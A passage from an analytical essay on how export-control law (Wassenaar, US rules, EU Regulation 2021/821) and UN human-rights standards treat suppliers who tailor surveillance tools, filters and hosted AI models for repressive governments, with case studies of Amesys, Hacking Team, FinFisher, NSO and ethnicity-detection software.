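"General purpose" has an unusual meaning here, because the definition classifies a part by the machine it fits into, such as a fighter jet or a machine tool, and not by whom it might harm. Another of the six conditions releases software that its maker developed exclusively for products that are not on the control list. This condition could release a module written to detect members of a banned religion if the module runs only on an unlisted network filter, even though its purpose is persecution. The most elaborate legal definition of special design therefore does little to help decide who is complicit.

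A rule on encryption comes closer to the popular view, because under it customization changes the seller's legal position. Many products that contain encryption, including network equipment, qualify for a standing exemption from licensing. Section 740.17(b)(2) of the regulations limits this exemption for products that a supplier has designed, modified, adapted or customized for government end users. Outside a group of mostly allied countries, the supplier needs a licence to sell such a version to a government, but not to a bank. The rule applies equally to a version for a tax office and one for the political police, so it can't be used to judge whether the customization was wrong.

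Section 742.7 separately controls police equipment but, as the Ninth Circuit noted, not computer networking software. Since 2020, however, officials have also considered human rights when reviewing licence applications for most other listed products. That review happens only if some rule requires a licence. Customizing an encrypted product for a ministry can therefore lead to a human rights review that the standard version would not require.

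American officials can also control sales by buyer. They keep an Entity List of foreign organizations that exporters may not supply without a licence, and in October 2019 they added the police of Xinjiang because of the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims. A company that ships equipment to a listed police force needs a licence even if the equipment is standard.

### The European test

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies the term "cyber-surveillance items" to dual-use products that are "specially designed" to let someone watch people covertly. They must do this by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some of these items are on the EU's control list, which follows Wassenaar's, and exporters always need a licence for them. Article 5 covers the rest in two ways:

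- If the authorities tell an exporter that an item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, the exporter needs a licence.
- If the exporter's own checks make it aware that the item is intended for such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

Member states may go further and require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspicion. Under Article 9, they may also control any unlisted dual-use item for human rights reasons.

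Article 5 requires both special design and knowledge. A company that knows its product will be used for repression has no duty under this article if the product is not a cyber-surveillance item. A pesticide rule with the same two requirements would have imposed no duty on Bruno Tesch, however much he knew, because Zyklon B was designed to kill vermin.

The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) say that an item is specially designed if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. This test is harder on sellers than the definition of tailoring in *Cox*, which protects any service with substantial lawful uses. The guidelines do not require the maker to have had a particular client in mind, so a surveillance tool sold from a catalogue counts as much as one made to order.

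Awareness means positive knowledge, so a theoretical risk is not enough, but the guidelines still expect exporters to investigate. They list warning signs, including marketing an item for covert surveillance, evidence that someone has misused a similar item, and a sale that includes items a client could use to "set up, customise or configure" a system known to be misused for repression. The guidelines therefore treat customization as the evidence view would suggest, as a reason to find out more about the client.

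The definition is hard to apply to facial recognition. Under the guidelines, cameras that film public places are not cyber-surveillance items, because they do not collect data from information or telecommunication systems. Software that analyses stored footage may be one, but only if its main purpose was covert surveillance. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, doubts that a system using footage from publicly visible cameras could meet that condition.

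According to the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone uses the data for a purpose that the people filmed do not know about. For example, passengers may think a station's cameras are there to deter thieves, when the police are using them to follow worshippers to a banned church. Even when the police use software covertly, exporters still have to decide whether its developer designed it mainly for covert surveillance.

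### Two versions of a network filter

Suppose a company sells a filter that inspects internet traffic and blocks particular sites. Schools use it to block pornography. An interior ministry tells the company that it will use the filter to block opposition newspapers.

The standard filter does not index messages or map anyone's contacts, so it falls outside Wassenaar's entry on internet surveillance. In the United States, the company may need a licence because of the filter's encryption or because officials have listed the ministry, but not because of the ministry's plans for the newspapers. In Europe, the guidelines generally exclude items for purely commercial uses, such as network security, from the definition of cyber-surveillance, although they advise exporters to remain vigilant because people have misused network equipment. The company therefore has no duty to report the sale under Article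 5, even though the ministry has told it what the filter is for.

Now suppose the company adds a module containing patterns of online activity typical of a banned religion, like the signatures that Cisco allegedly built for China's Golden Shield. If the module only blocks the religion's websites, it may still fall outside the European definition, even though the company tailored it to religious persecution. The definition covers surveillance, and much censorship doesn't involve any, because a filter can block a page without collecting anything about the reader.

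If the module also records who tried to open the pages, it monitors people without their knowledge and has no other obvious purpose. It would then very probably count as specially designed for covert surveillance. The company could hardly claim not to know why the ministry wanted it, and would have to notify the authorities. The company might still argue that the filter is a separate, standard product and that only the module needs a licence.

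American law could treat the same module more leniently. The entry on internet surveillance would apply only if the whole system met all its technical conditions, though searching for members of a religion would count as searching by group membership. The encryption rule seems more likely to require a licence, because the company has customized the filter for a government. If it does, officials could refuse the licence on human rights grounds.

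### A language model as a hosted service

The third product is a general language model that runs on supplier B's own servers. B sells the ministry access, knowing that it is hunting dissidents, and the ministry sends the model posts and receives answers. Article 5 does not require B to report the sale, because nobody designed the model mainly for covert surveillance. The guidelines do say that cameras that are not cyber-surveillance items by themselves could become part of one when combined with AI, and the same could be true of a language model connected to intercepted messages. But if the ministry makes that connection itself, no company has exported the combined system.

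It is also unclear whether B exports anything. The European Union's definition of an export includes making software available in electronic form to people abroad. One could argue that hosted access does this, or that it does not because the software stays on B's servers and only its answers are sent abroad.

US officials have already treated such access as an export. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The models were general-purpose, and the requirement applied regardless of what a foreign user wanted them for.

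In January 2025, the American AI Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for the unpublished weights of the most powerful AI models and worldwide controls on advanced chips. The government never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, and formally did so in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Any new licensing scheme for weights might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that such a scheme should include free speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

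The November rule also restricts remote access to computing power. An exporter needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to organizations with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. These countries include China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A data centre that later starts providing such a service also needs a licence. The requirement depends on where the customer is based and how much computing it uses. A ministry could probably sort a great many posts without using enough to come under the rule, but a Chinese company training a large weather-forecasting model might need a licensed supplier.

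Europe has also concentrated on hardware. In September 2026 the Commission added advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to its control list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU's governments and parliament have two months to object before the changes are published and take effect.

Fine-tuning could change the European result. Supplier C fine-tunes its model to find dissidents, so that is clearly the main purpose of its version. The guidelines treat hidden uses of openly gathered data as potentially covert. This use could qualify even though anyone can read the posts, because people who criticize a government online do not necessarily expect it to collect and classify everything they write. I think C would have to notify the authorities, though the guidelines do not discuss a case like this.

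Supplier D also trains the ministry's officers to use the model to find dissidents. The European Union's regulation counts training, maintenance and advice as technical assistance, but Article 8 requires permission for such assistance only in connection with weapons of mass destruction, certain military uses, or parts for illegally exported arms. Member states can extend this requirement to assistance with unlisted products, but the uses it covers do not include repression. D's training therefore needs no permission under Article 8, even though it may be the most closely tailored part of D's service. American controls on technical services likewise focus on weapons and foreign military intelligence.

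| Rule | Standard filter | Filter that records believers | Hosted general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar entry on internet surveillance | Does not apply | Applies only if the system meets every technical condition | Does not apply |
| American encryption rule | Usually exempt from a licence | Licence likely if it contains encryption | Unlikely to apply |
| Article 5 of the EU regulation | No duty to notify, even with knowledge | Must notify | No duty to notify, even with knowledge |
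| American controls by buyer | Licence needed if the buyer is on the list | Same | Depends on whether access is an export |

### Objections to the rules

Businesses complain that the European terms are too vague. When the Commission published draft guidelines in 2023, DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for technology companies, objected that the draft treated an item as specially designed if it was "at least suitable" for covert surveillance. An ordinary office network tool might meet that standard. The final version still mentions suitability but adds the test of main purpose, which answers much of the objection. It does not explain how to identify the main purpose of a product built for several uses.

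According to SIPRI, exporters had made little use of Article 5 by October 2024, probably because they were unsure how to apply it. Companies had asked for worked examples, but the final guidelines contain no case studies. The guidelines correctly note that nobody can list every product that might need control, but officials could still publish fictional cases, as SIPRI suggests. A case about a filter with a module for one religion would help exporters more than the guidelines' dictionary definitions of "monitoring" and "collecting".

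Security researchers objected to the 2013 entry on intrusion software for a different reason. To study attacks, they build and exchange the same kinds of tools that spies use, often across borders. In 2015 the American government proposed a broad version of the controls, then withdrew it after researchers and companies protested. Wassenaar's members narrowed the entry in 2017 and exempted technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. This was a better solution than refining the meaning of special design, because a researcher and a secret policeman may need identical tools for different purposes.

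According to SIPRI, the EU's list of surveillance technology contains only items that developers made specifically for police and intelligence agencies. Governments feared that controlling products with many civilian uses would disrupt trade in legitimate security tools. This caution is reasonable when deciding who needs a licence for every sale, but it doesn't show that a company is innocent if it sells a general product knowing a particular client's plans.

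A third objection is that companies can evade the rules by relabelling their products. A company could call its surveillance system a tool for managing network quality, which Wassenaar's entry exempts. American law partly prevents this. To use the release for general-purpose items, an exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans or contracts, so relabelling an old product is not enough. A company that plans ahead can write suitable documents from the start, but it would have to keep its engineers' specifications and sales material consistent with them. European officials can also compare a product's label with its technical features and advertising.

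Dividing up the work is a more serious loophole than relabelling. A company can export a standard filter and leave a contractor in the client's country to write the custom module. Under the European guidelines, exporters should consider whether their product could become part of an abusive system, but Article 5 applies only if the product itself is specially designed for covert surveillance. The company can therefore know exactly what the contractor will add without having to report it.

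Critics also think the rules have had too little effect. Halim (2026) argues in *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA* that weak EU controls leave the surveillance trade in the Middle East and North Africa largely unchecked. The regulation requires the European Commission to evaluate how Article 5 is working, and the Commission invited comments between July and October 2026 through its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*.

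Giving special design a smaller role would improve these rules. Companies that make surveillance products would still have to investigate their clients, but any exporter of a dual-use product would have to notify the authorities if it had positive knowledge that a client would use the product for serious repression. B would then have to report its sale to the ministry, provided that the law also treated hosted access as an export. Exporters would not have to monitor all their clients, since the duty to notify would apply only to what they already knew. Because this would give some companies a reason to avoid learning about their clients, makers of surveillance products would need to keep their separate duty to investigate.

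## Human rights standards for companies

Under European export rules, supplier B may not have to tell anyone that it is selling its general model to a ministry it knows is hunting dissidents. But if B does nothing about the hunt, it falls short of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles apply to companies of every size and in every industry but create no new legal obligations.

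### Three relations to harm

The action a company should take under the principles depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it through a business relationship. The examples below come from 2017 advice on banking by the UN human rights office (OHCHR).

| Relation | Example | What the company should do | Remedy for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | A bank discriminates against women when it hires | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in it |
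| Contributing | A bank finances a project that clearly risks forcing people from their homes, and does not press its client to prevent this | Stop or prevent its contribution, and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm | Provide or cooperate in its share |
| Directly linked | A bank finances a project whose operator breaks agreed safety rules | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm | Not required, though it may help |

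Leverage is the ability to change the wrongdoer's behaviour. A company without enough leverage should try to get more, for example by acting with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after asking whether leaving would itself harm people's rights.

A company can be directly linked to a harm it doesn't know about, but only through its product. If the ministry uses B's model only to process passports and finds dissidents by other means, B is not directly linked to the search for them, even though its client has a terrible record.

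The UN's commentary discusses complicity where companies contribute, or are seen as contributing, to abuses by others. A company directly linked to an abuse therefore might not be complicit, but it still has to act.

### How a linked company becomes a contributor

In early 2017, a group of large banks argued that a bank normally contributes to harm only through its own activities, such as its employment practices. They also claimed that a loan for a specific project brings a bank closer to a client's abuses than a general loan does. This second claim resembles the popular view of tailoring, with the general loan corresponding to the standard product.

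The Harvard professor John Ruggie, who had produced the principles for the UN, rejected both claims. Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, described a continuum between contributing and being directly linked. A company's place on it depends on factors that include:

- how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm;
- how far it could or should have known about the harm;
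- how good its efforts to reduce the harm were.

His example was a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. A bank that makes the loan without a thorough investigation and strict conditions contributes to any abuses that follow, even though the loan is not for a particular prison.

OHCHR took the same view that June and described two ways a bank can contribute to harm. It can incentivize harm through a specific action that makes the client more likely to cause it, such as recommending cost cuts that will probably destroy the livelihoods of people nearby. It can also facilitate harm if it knows or should know about a risk and does nothing to make the client deal with it. A bank that takes reasonable steps is in principle only linked to the harm, even if the harm still happens, because contribution depends on the bank's conduct.

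If a bank learns of an abuse during a loan and keeps lending without raising the matter with the client's board, enlisting other lenders or attaching conditions to new funding, it may also eventually become a contributor to the abuse.

Neither Ruggie's factors nor the advice to banks mentions product modification, training or marketing. The UN's work on technology comes closer to covering them. OHCHR's *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022) counts design, development, marketing, sale, licensing and deployment among a technology company's own activities. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) lists similar activities through which a company may contribute to harm. Both lists cover fine-tuning and brochures. Neither mentions training officers, though that could be part of deployment. But both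 also include ordinary sales, so they do not distinguish suppliers that tailor their products from those that do not.

### The four suppliers on the continuum

Supplier A knows nothing about the ministry, but if officers use its model in the hunt, A is directly linked to the harm and should act once it finds out. If A should have known about this use, it might already be contributing to the harm. The principles allow a company with many clients to investigate the riskiest ones first, and an account registered to an interior ministry would be a sensible place to start.

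B knows about the hunt, so if it carries on as usual, it contributes to the harm by facilitating it. It could move back towards being only linked to the harm by forbidding the hunt in its contract, checking how the ministry uses the model and suspending the accounts of officers who break the rule. If the hunt continued anyway, B should consider ending its business with the ministry.

Tailoring matters in C's case because C fine-tunes its model to find dissidents. OHCHR is lenient towards banks that take precautions because it does not regard lending as inherently problematic. The same could be said of providing access to a general model, but not of training a model on dissidents' posts so that the police can find more of them. B can keep its client if it takes precautions. Even with an excellent human rights policy, C would still be contributing to the harm until it stopped the work its client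 is paying for.

D contributes in the same way and also gives the officers lessons. It probably has more leverage too, because the ministry would struggle to replace a custom service that D hosts, so D is expected to do more to reduce the harm. But D does not cause the arrests, because its work leads to them only through the officers' decisions. It could cause a different harm by itself, for example by breaking into private messages to collect training data.

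A company can tailor a product for a client without contributing to the abuse it is used for. The engineers who thought they were building a spam filter would be only directly linked to the hunt if they had investigated properly and had no reason to doubt their client.

C and D should also help to provide a remedy, which might include an apology, compensation and a guarantee that the harm will not recur. The ministry remains responsible for its own part, and if it refuses to pay, C does not necessarily have to cover the whole cost. OHCHR gives no formula for dividing the cost.

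### The State Department's guidance

The US State Department (2020) applied the UN principles to surveillance products in voluntary guidance for companies that deal with foreign governments. Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020) describes the guidance as particularly useful for sales that need no export licence.

Much of the guidance consists of "red flags". An earlier draft (2019) of the US State Department's *Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology with Surveillance Capabilities* defines a red flag as any information that calls for follow-up or further investigation, and cautions that some matter more than others. The red flag most relevant to customization is a sale of products or services that could help someone build, customize or configure a system known for human rights abuses. The European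 Union's later guidelines contain almost the same warning.

This red flag applies both to suppliers that do the tailoring themselves and to companies that sell standard components. A company that sells a standard component should investigate if the buyer could use it to customize an abusive system. It is unclear whether the State Department still endorses the guidance in 2026. The guidance was voluntary, so withdrawing it would not release companies from any legal duty.

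### Complaints against Gamma and Trovicor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, has its own guidelines for multinational companies. Since 2011 they have included the UN's three categories of company involvement in harm. The guidelines are voluntary, but each participating government has a National Contact Point that considers complaints and offers mediation.

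In February 2013, Privacy International and four other groups complained about Gamma International, a British company that sold the spyware FinFisher. They alleged that Bahrain had used it against democracy activists, and that security forces then detained and tortured some of them. The UK National Contact Point (2013) agreed to examine the complaint. Analysts had found that malware sent to activists resembled Gamma's product and had links to sites registered to Gamma. The malware's server also seemed to be receiving regular updates.

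The complainants argued that Gamma could have made the spyware ineffective by withholding those updates. If so, maintaining the spyware would have given Gamma leverage as well as a larger part in the harm. Gamma replied that its contracts prevented it from naming its clients, and that nobody would buy a surveillance system that the supplier could shut down remotely. The managing director of a related German company had denied selling the product to Bahrain and suggested that someone might have used a stolen demonstration copy.

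In December 2014 the British contact point found that Gamma had acted inconsistently with the guidelines. According to OECD Watch, the contact point criticized the company for having no due diligence process and for not committing to any binding human rights standards. It could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain. Privacy International's *OECD Complaint v. Gamma (Surveillance Technology Exports from UK to Bahrain)* lists failures to have a human rights policy and to investigate risks among the breaches, but no breach of the provisions on causing, contributing to or being directly linked to harm.

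Gamma lost because it had not tried to find out how clients might use its product, so the contact point did not need to decide whether Gamma had customized the product. But Gamma's secrecy helped it, because without proof of a sale the contact point could not hold the company responsible for what happened in Bahrain.

The UK National Contact Point's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016) concluded that Gamma had made "no progress (or effort)" towards meeting its recommendations. By then, leaked data appeared to show that Gamma had communicated with a Bahraini customer between 2010 and 2012. The contact point noted this evidence but did not reopen the question of supply.

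The same groups had also complained to the German contact point about Trovicor, a German company that sold monitoring systems. OECD Watch reports that the German officials considered the allegations about Bahrain unsubstantiated and offered mediation only on Trovicor's management system. The complainants refused the offer, and the officials closed the case in May 2014.

### Elastic categories and weak enforcement

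OHCHR admits that it can be hard to say exactly where direct linkage ends and contribution begins. *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017), by the law firm Debevoise and the consultancy Enodo, proposes firmer definitions. It rejects the idea of a continuum between the categories and bases them on risk and benefit, so that a company can be directly linked only to a harm from which it benefits. B would be directly linked to the harm if it charged by use, because it would earn money from every search for a dissident, but it might not be if it charged a flat fee.

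Ruggie (2017) called the benefit test "entirely new and arbitrary". In *John Ruggie clarifies key terms of UN Guiding Principles*, he also objected to a proposal to treat conduct that "materially increases" the risk of harm as a sign of causing that harm. Under that proposal, C might be causing the arrests, even though officers decide whom to arrest.

Ruggie was right that these definitions depart from the UN principles, and it would be odd if B could escape responsibility by changing how it bills. But under his continuum, people can easily disagree about which steps are reasonable. B's lawyers might think a warning letter to the ministry was enough, while a dissident in prison would probably expect B to close the account. A company can exploit this uncertainty by writing policies that change little about what it sells.

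The rules on remedy have a similar weakness. If a company denies that it contributed, OHCHR does not expect it to provide a remedy until a court or another binding process requires one. The company should cooperate with legitimate complaint procedures in the meantime, but as Gamma's case shows, little may happen if it does not. Amnesty International has called for human rights experts to assess complaints to the British contact point, which might improve the decisions but would not make them binding.

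Outsiders also have trouble checking what companies do. Computer Weekly's *Surveillance tech firms complicit in MENA human rights abuses* reported on a survey of companies selling surveillance technology in the Middle East and North Africa. None of the companies would say which governments they supplied. Four said they assessed their effects on human rights, but none disclosed details of their due diligence.

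Supporters of due-diligence laws reply that governments can turn these expectations into legal duties. France did so in 2017 for companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. These companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses, and victims can seek damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. The European Union adopted a broader directive in 2024 but cut it back in early 2026. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029. The EU also dropped its common rules on civil liability, so victims must rely on national law.

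These laws deal mainly with how companies and their suppliers make products, and much less with how clients use them. The French law covers a company's own activities and those of its subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers. The European directive extends to some businesses that distribute, transport or store a company's products, but not to the clients who use them. A dissident could argue that C's fine-tuning is part of C's own operations, which both laws cover. That argument would be harder to make against B, because the harm comes from how the ministry uses a standard product. A ten-person contractor that fine-tuned the same model would be too small for either law, although the UN principles would still apply to it.

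## What surveillance companies did for their clients

Gamma avoided a finding about Bahrain because it would not name its clients and nobody could prove the sale. Outsiders know about such sales mostly from leaks, lawsuits, abandoned police offices and documents that companies left on their own websites. In the best-known cases, suppliers seldom designed a repressive feature for a single client. More often they sold a surveillance product from their catalogue, helped the client use it and let the client choose the targets.

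### Interception in Libya and Egypt

In August 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's government was collapsing, Wall Street Journal reporters found an abandoned internet monitoring room in Tripoli. In *Colonel Qadhafi's Tech Support*, Mutter quotes their description of training manuals and a warning sign bearing the name of the French company Amesys. Its Eagle system copied internet traffic so officers could search it. According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, engineers at a Libyan internet provider said one device copied everything on the country's main fibre-optic line and another did the same at the switchboard for broadband connections.

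Amesys described a much smaller sale, saying that its 2007 contract covered analysis equipment for a few thousand internet lines. The Hindu's *How technology helped build a dystopia* finds this impossible to reconcile with the company's brochure, and Statewatch's *French firm Amesys criticised for selling to Gaddafi's Libya* cites a 2008 company presentation on moving from lawful to "massive" interception. But this sales material shows what Amesys offered without proving what Libya bought, so the engineers' account of the two devices is better evidence against the company.

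The documents on customization also show what a company proposed, which may not be what it sold. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Was Gaddafi ‘cyber spying’ on opponents in the UK?* (2011) describes an unsigned draft contract and a technical specification from 2006. Amesys proposed to send two engineers to Tripoli to train Libyan staff and to have three more custom-design a way to secretly turn chosen people's mobile phones into microphones. The company replied that the contract it eventually signed did not cover phone lines. If that is true, Amesys never sold the most closely tailored part of its proposal.

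A March 2009 draft of the Eagle manual is harder for Amesys to explain. One screenshot shows about 40 email addresses and phone numbers, including those of Libyan dissidents in a network based in London, Washington and Helsinki. Amesys said that the customer had provided the screenshots and that only the Libyan authorities operated the equipment. Even so, whoever wrote the manual had the dissidents' addresses on the screen, but may not have recognized them.

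The complainants in the French case describe a standard product that the client adapted. *L'affaire Amesys* (2016), by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), says that Eagle could single out a group of people by criteria the user defined. But FIDH cites a former French intelligence officer who told a newspaper about identifying suspects by keyword, refining the keywords and following the results with Libyan officials. If French staff helped choose the keywords, they were doing much the same work as supplier C, which fine-tunes its model to find dissidents, but they didn't have to change the software.

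FIDH and the French League for Human Rights filed a criminal complaint in October 2011. The Paris prosecutors opposed an investigation, arguing that selling equipment to a state could not in itself be part of a crime. An investigating judge opened one anyway, and an appeal court upheld that decision in January 2013. In 2021, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, investigating judges charged the company, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. The appeal court later threw out the charges against the employees and upheld the others.

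TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026) lists an investigation of French "economic actors" over torture in Libya, apparently this one, as complete. After an investigation ends, the judges can order a trial or dismiss the case. The executives deny the charges.

Any trial would have to connect Eagle to particular victims. One complainant, a student in Tripoli, said officers tortured her during an interrogation in which they showed her printed emails and Facebook conversations and played recordings of her Skype calls. Amesys says its system could not intercept Skype, so the recordings may have come from somewhere else. The emails could have come from Eagle, but it was not the only system in use. RFE/RL reports that a South African company, VASTech, had set up a centre that monitored international phone calls. Prosecutors of Gerhard Peters, who supplied the SS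 with Zyklon B, had similar trouble proving that his particular shipments had killed anyone.

Amesys's technology later reached Egypt through another French company. Nexa Technologies (2022) wrote in a letter that it had bought Amesys's intellectual property and turned it into a product called Cerebro. Nexa said that Cerebro extracted only metadata, such as which internet address had connected to which server, and that French export officials had authorized the sale. A press report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French technology firm Nexa indicted for "complicity in torture and enforced disappearances"* (2021) describes a more powerful system, which could use an email address to follow a target's communications in real time.

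Even Nexa's description is less reassuring than the company suggests, because a record of who connected to an opposition website can serve as a list of suspects even if nobody can read what they wrote. Nexa has also changed its account of when Egypt stopped using the system, from 2021 in the 2022 letter to around 2019 in Nexa Technologies (2024).

French judges charged four managers and then the company with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances. VOA reported that an appeal court quashed the charges in December 2022 but left the investigation open. Nexa attributes that decision partly to Cerebro's limited abilities and the export approval. TRIAL International (2024) reports that a key witness later gave evidence about the alleged use of the technology against Egyptian opponents. By then Nexa had left the interception business, saying that a medium-sized company could not know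 enough about world politics to judge its clients. That is a sensible reason to stop selling to security agencies, but it does little to excuse the earlier sale, because the client's record was well known.

### Spyware with a support desk

Spyware infects a particular person's phone or computer, so its users often need help with particular targets. In July 2015, a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of files from the Italian company Hacking Team, including its support records. The company sold the same main product, Remote Control System, to police and intelligence agencies in dozens of countries. But to infect someone, a client could send the support desk a document or web link that the target was likely to open. Staff then added an exploit, code that uses a flaw in other software to install the spyware, and sent the document or link back.

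Surveillance companies tailored their help in a way that a product description would not reveal. Their staff fitted each file to one infection, and this work came only a step or two before the harm. Staff did not necessarily know who the target was, but they could have inferred a good deal from a document about a conference on exiled journalists, unlike a restaurant menu.

Hacking Team had plenty of other information about how some clients used its software. In 2014, Human Rights Watch documented Ethiopia's use of it against journalists and opposition members abroad, as its report *Looking the Other Way* (2026) notes. In March 2015, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported new attacks on Ethiopian journalists in the United States. The leaked emails show that Hacking Team's staff suspended support, complained about the client's clumsy use of the software, and then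 discussed a new contract. Hacking Team said it had sold its products lawfully and only to governments. Italy revoked the company's general export licence in 2016, and the company became part of a new firm, Memento Labs, in 2019.

In August 2014, a similar leak exposed FinFisher, Gamma's spyware. The files included requests for help from a client in Bahrain who kept losing contact with infected computers. The activist group Bahrain Watch identified 77 computers in the records, some belonging to lawyers and opposition politicians. This support was ordinary troubleshooting that any customer might have received, and the leak did not show that anyone had designed features specially for Bahrain. In 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the German FinFisher companies with supplying Turkey's intelligence service without an export licence.

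Two Bahraini activists living in Britain, Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, are suing Bahrain. Their solicitors, Leigh Day (2026), say Bahrain's agents infected the men's computers with FinFisher's software in 2011. According to Human Rights First's *UK Supreme Court Clears the Way for Activists to Sue Bahrain*, the software let its operators listen and watch through a device's microphone and camera. Both men say they suffered psychiatric harm when they learned of the hacking from disclosures in 2014.

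On 27 July 2026, three of the five judges in the UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* held that Bahrain had no immunity. A British statute removes a foreign state's immunity for personal injury caused by an act in the United Kingdom. Bahrain's agents were probably abroad and ran the spyware through a server in Bahrain. The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain from abroad is an act in Britain, just as causing an explosion there with a drone controlled from abroad would be. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that an agent acts where he types the commands, even if they have effects elsewhere.

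The judges assumed the allegations were true, so no court has yet found that Bahrain hacked anyone. The ruling also did not address what the supplier did. But it gives victims a way to sue the state itself, and a trial might force Bahrain to disclose what it bought and how much help came with it.

### Vendors that ran the operation

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without any action by its owner. NSO has long said that its government clients operate Pegasus and choose the targets. WhatsApp challenged part of that claim when it sued NSO in California in October 2019, alleging that the company had used WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 devices.

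WhatsApp's lawyers drew on the testimony of NSO's own employees to describe how an attack worked:

1. The client entered a phone number and gave the instruction to install.
2. NSO's system sent disguised messages to the phone through WhatsApp.
3. The messages made the phone fetch the spyware from another server.
4. The phone's data then passed through NSO's system to the client.

The lawyers concluded that the client did little more than place an order. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable for breaking computer-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. Hamilton reduced the award to about $4 million in October and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed.

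None of this depended on customization, because NSO had designed the same method of attack for many clients. The suit was about what NSO did to WhatsApp, so Hamilton did not have to decide whether the company was complicit in what governments did to the people they spied on. But the evidence is relevant to that question too, because a supplier that runs most of an attack is much more closely involved than one that adapts some software and hands it over, even if every client gets the same service.

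Contractors in the United Arab Emirates allegedly did the hacking themselves. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had worked on an Emirati programme, first for an American contractor and then for DarkMatter, a company in Abu Dhabi. DarkMatter's chief executive denied that the company had carried out such operations. In 2021, three former managers agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve American criminal charges.

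Loujain AlHathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, is suing the same three men and DarkMatter. She alleges that they hacked her iPhone to track her communications and movements, according to EFF's *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter Group* (2022). EFF, which represents her, describes a programme that former intelligence operatives created and ran to identify and monitor activists, journalists and others the Emirates saw as enemies. If that is right, the operatives were principals in the hacking and at most accomplices in whatever governments did with the results.

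Her suit relies on an American anti-hacking statute and accuses the defendants of aiding crimes against humanity. The Supreme Court's decision in the Cisco case probably defeats the aiding claim, but not the hacking claim. So a contractor that hacks a phone may now be easier to sue in the United States than one that builds a custom system for the police to operate.

### Products that sort people by group

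Operators of the spyware Pegasus have to enter a target's phone number. But software that sorts faces by ethnicity can help police find people whose names they don't know, so its categories matter more than most technical settings.

In December 2020, the Washington Post and IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, reported on a 2018 Huawei document publicly available on the company's website. The document recorded a test of face recognition software from Megvii, another Chinese company, on Huawei's video equipment. One of the functions that passed was an alarm for Uyghur faces. Huawei replied that this was only a test, that nobody had used the system in the real world, and that the company supplied general-purpose products, not custom algorithms. Megvii said it did not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups.

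Huawei's reply relies on the popular view of customization. Even if Megvii wrote the whole algorithm, Huawei had checked that an alarm for detecting members of an ethnic group worked on its equipment, and its staff almost certainly knew what the alarm was for. But the document does not show that any police force bought the combined system, so it is better evidence of what the companies were willing to build than of what they contributed to repression.

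Other companies described ethnicity detection in their ordinary technical documentation. In December 2020, IPVM and the New York Times found that Alibaba's cloud documentation described a content-moderation service that could recognize Uyghurs in pictures and videos. Alibaba said that its engineers had tried the feature only in a testing environment, that no customer had used it and that it had removed the ethnic labels. In February 2021, IPVM and the Los Angeles Times reported on a guide by the camera maker Dahua that described alerting police when software detected a Uyghur. Dahua denied offering products that detect ethnicity.

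A company that offers an ethnic label to every customer is like a factory that sells identical thumbscrews from a catalogue, because neither tailors its product to a particular buyer. Unlike thumbscrews, ethnic labels can have a legitimate purpose. Researchers, for example, use them to measure whether face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups, but that use does not explain an automatic warning to the police.

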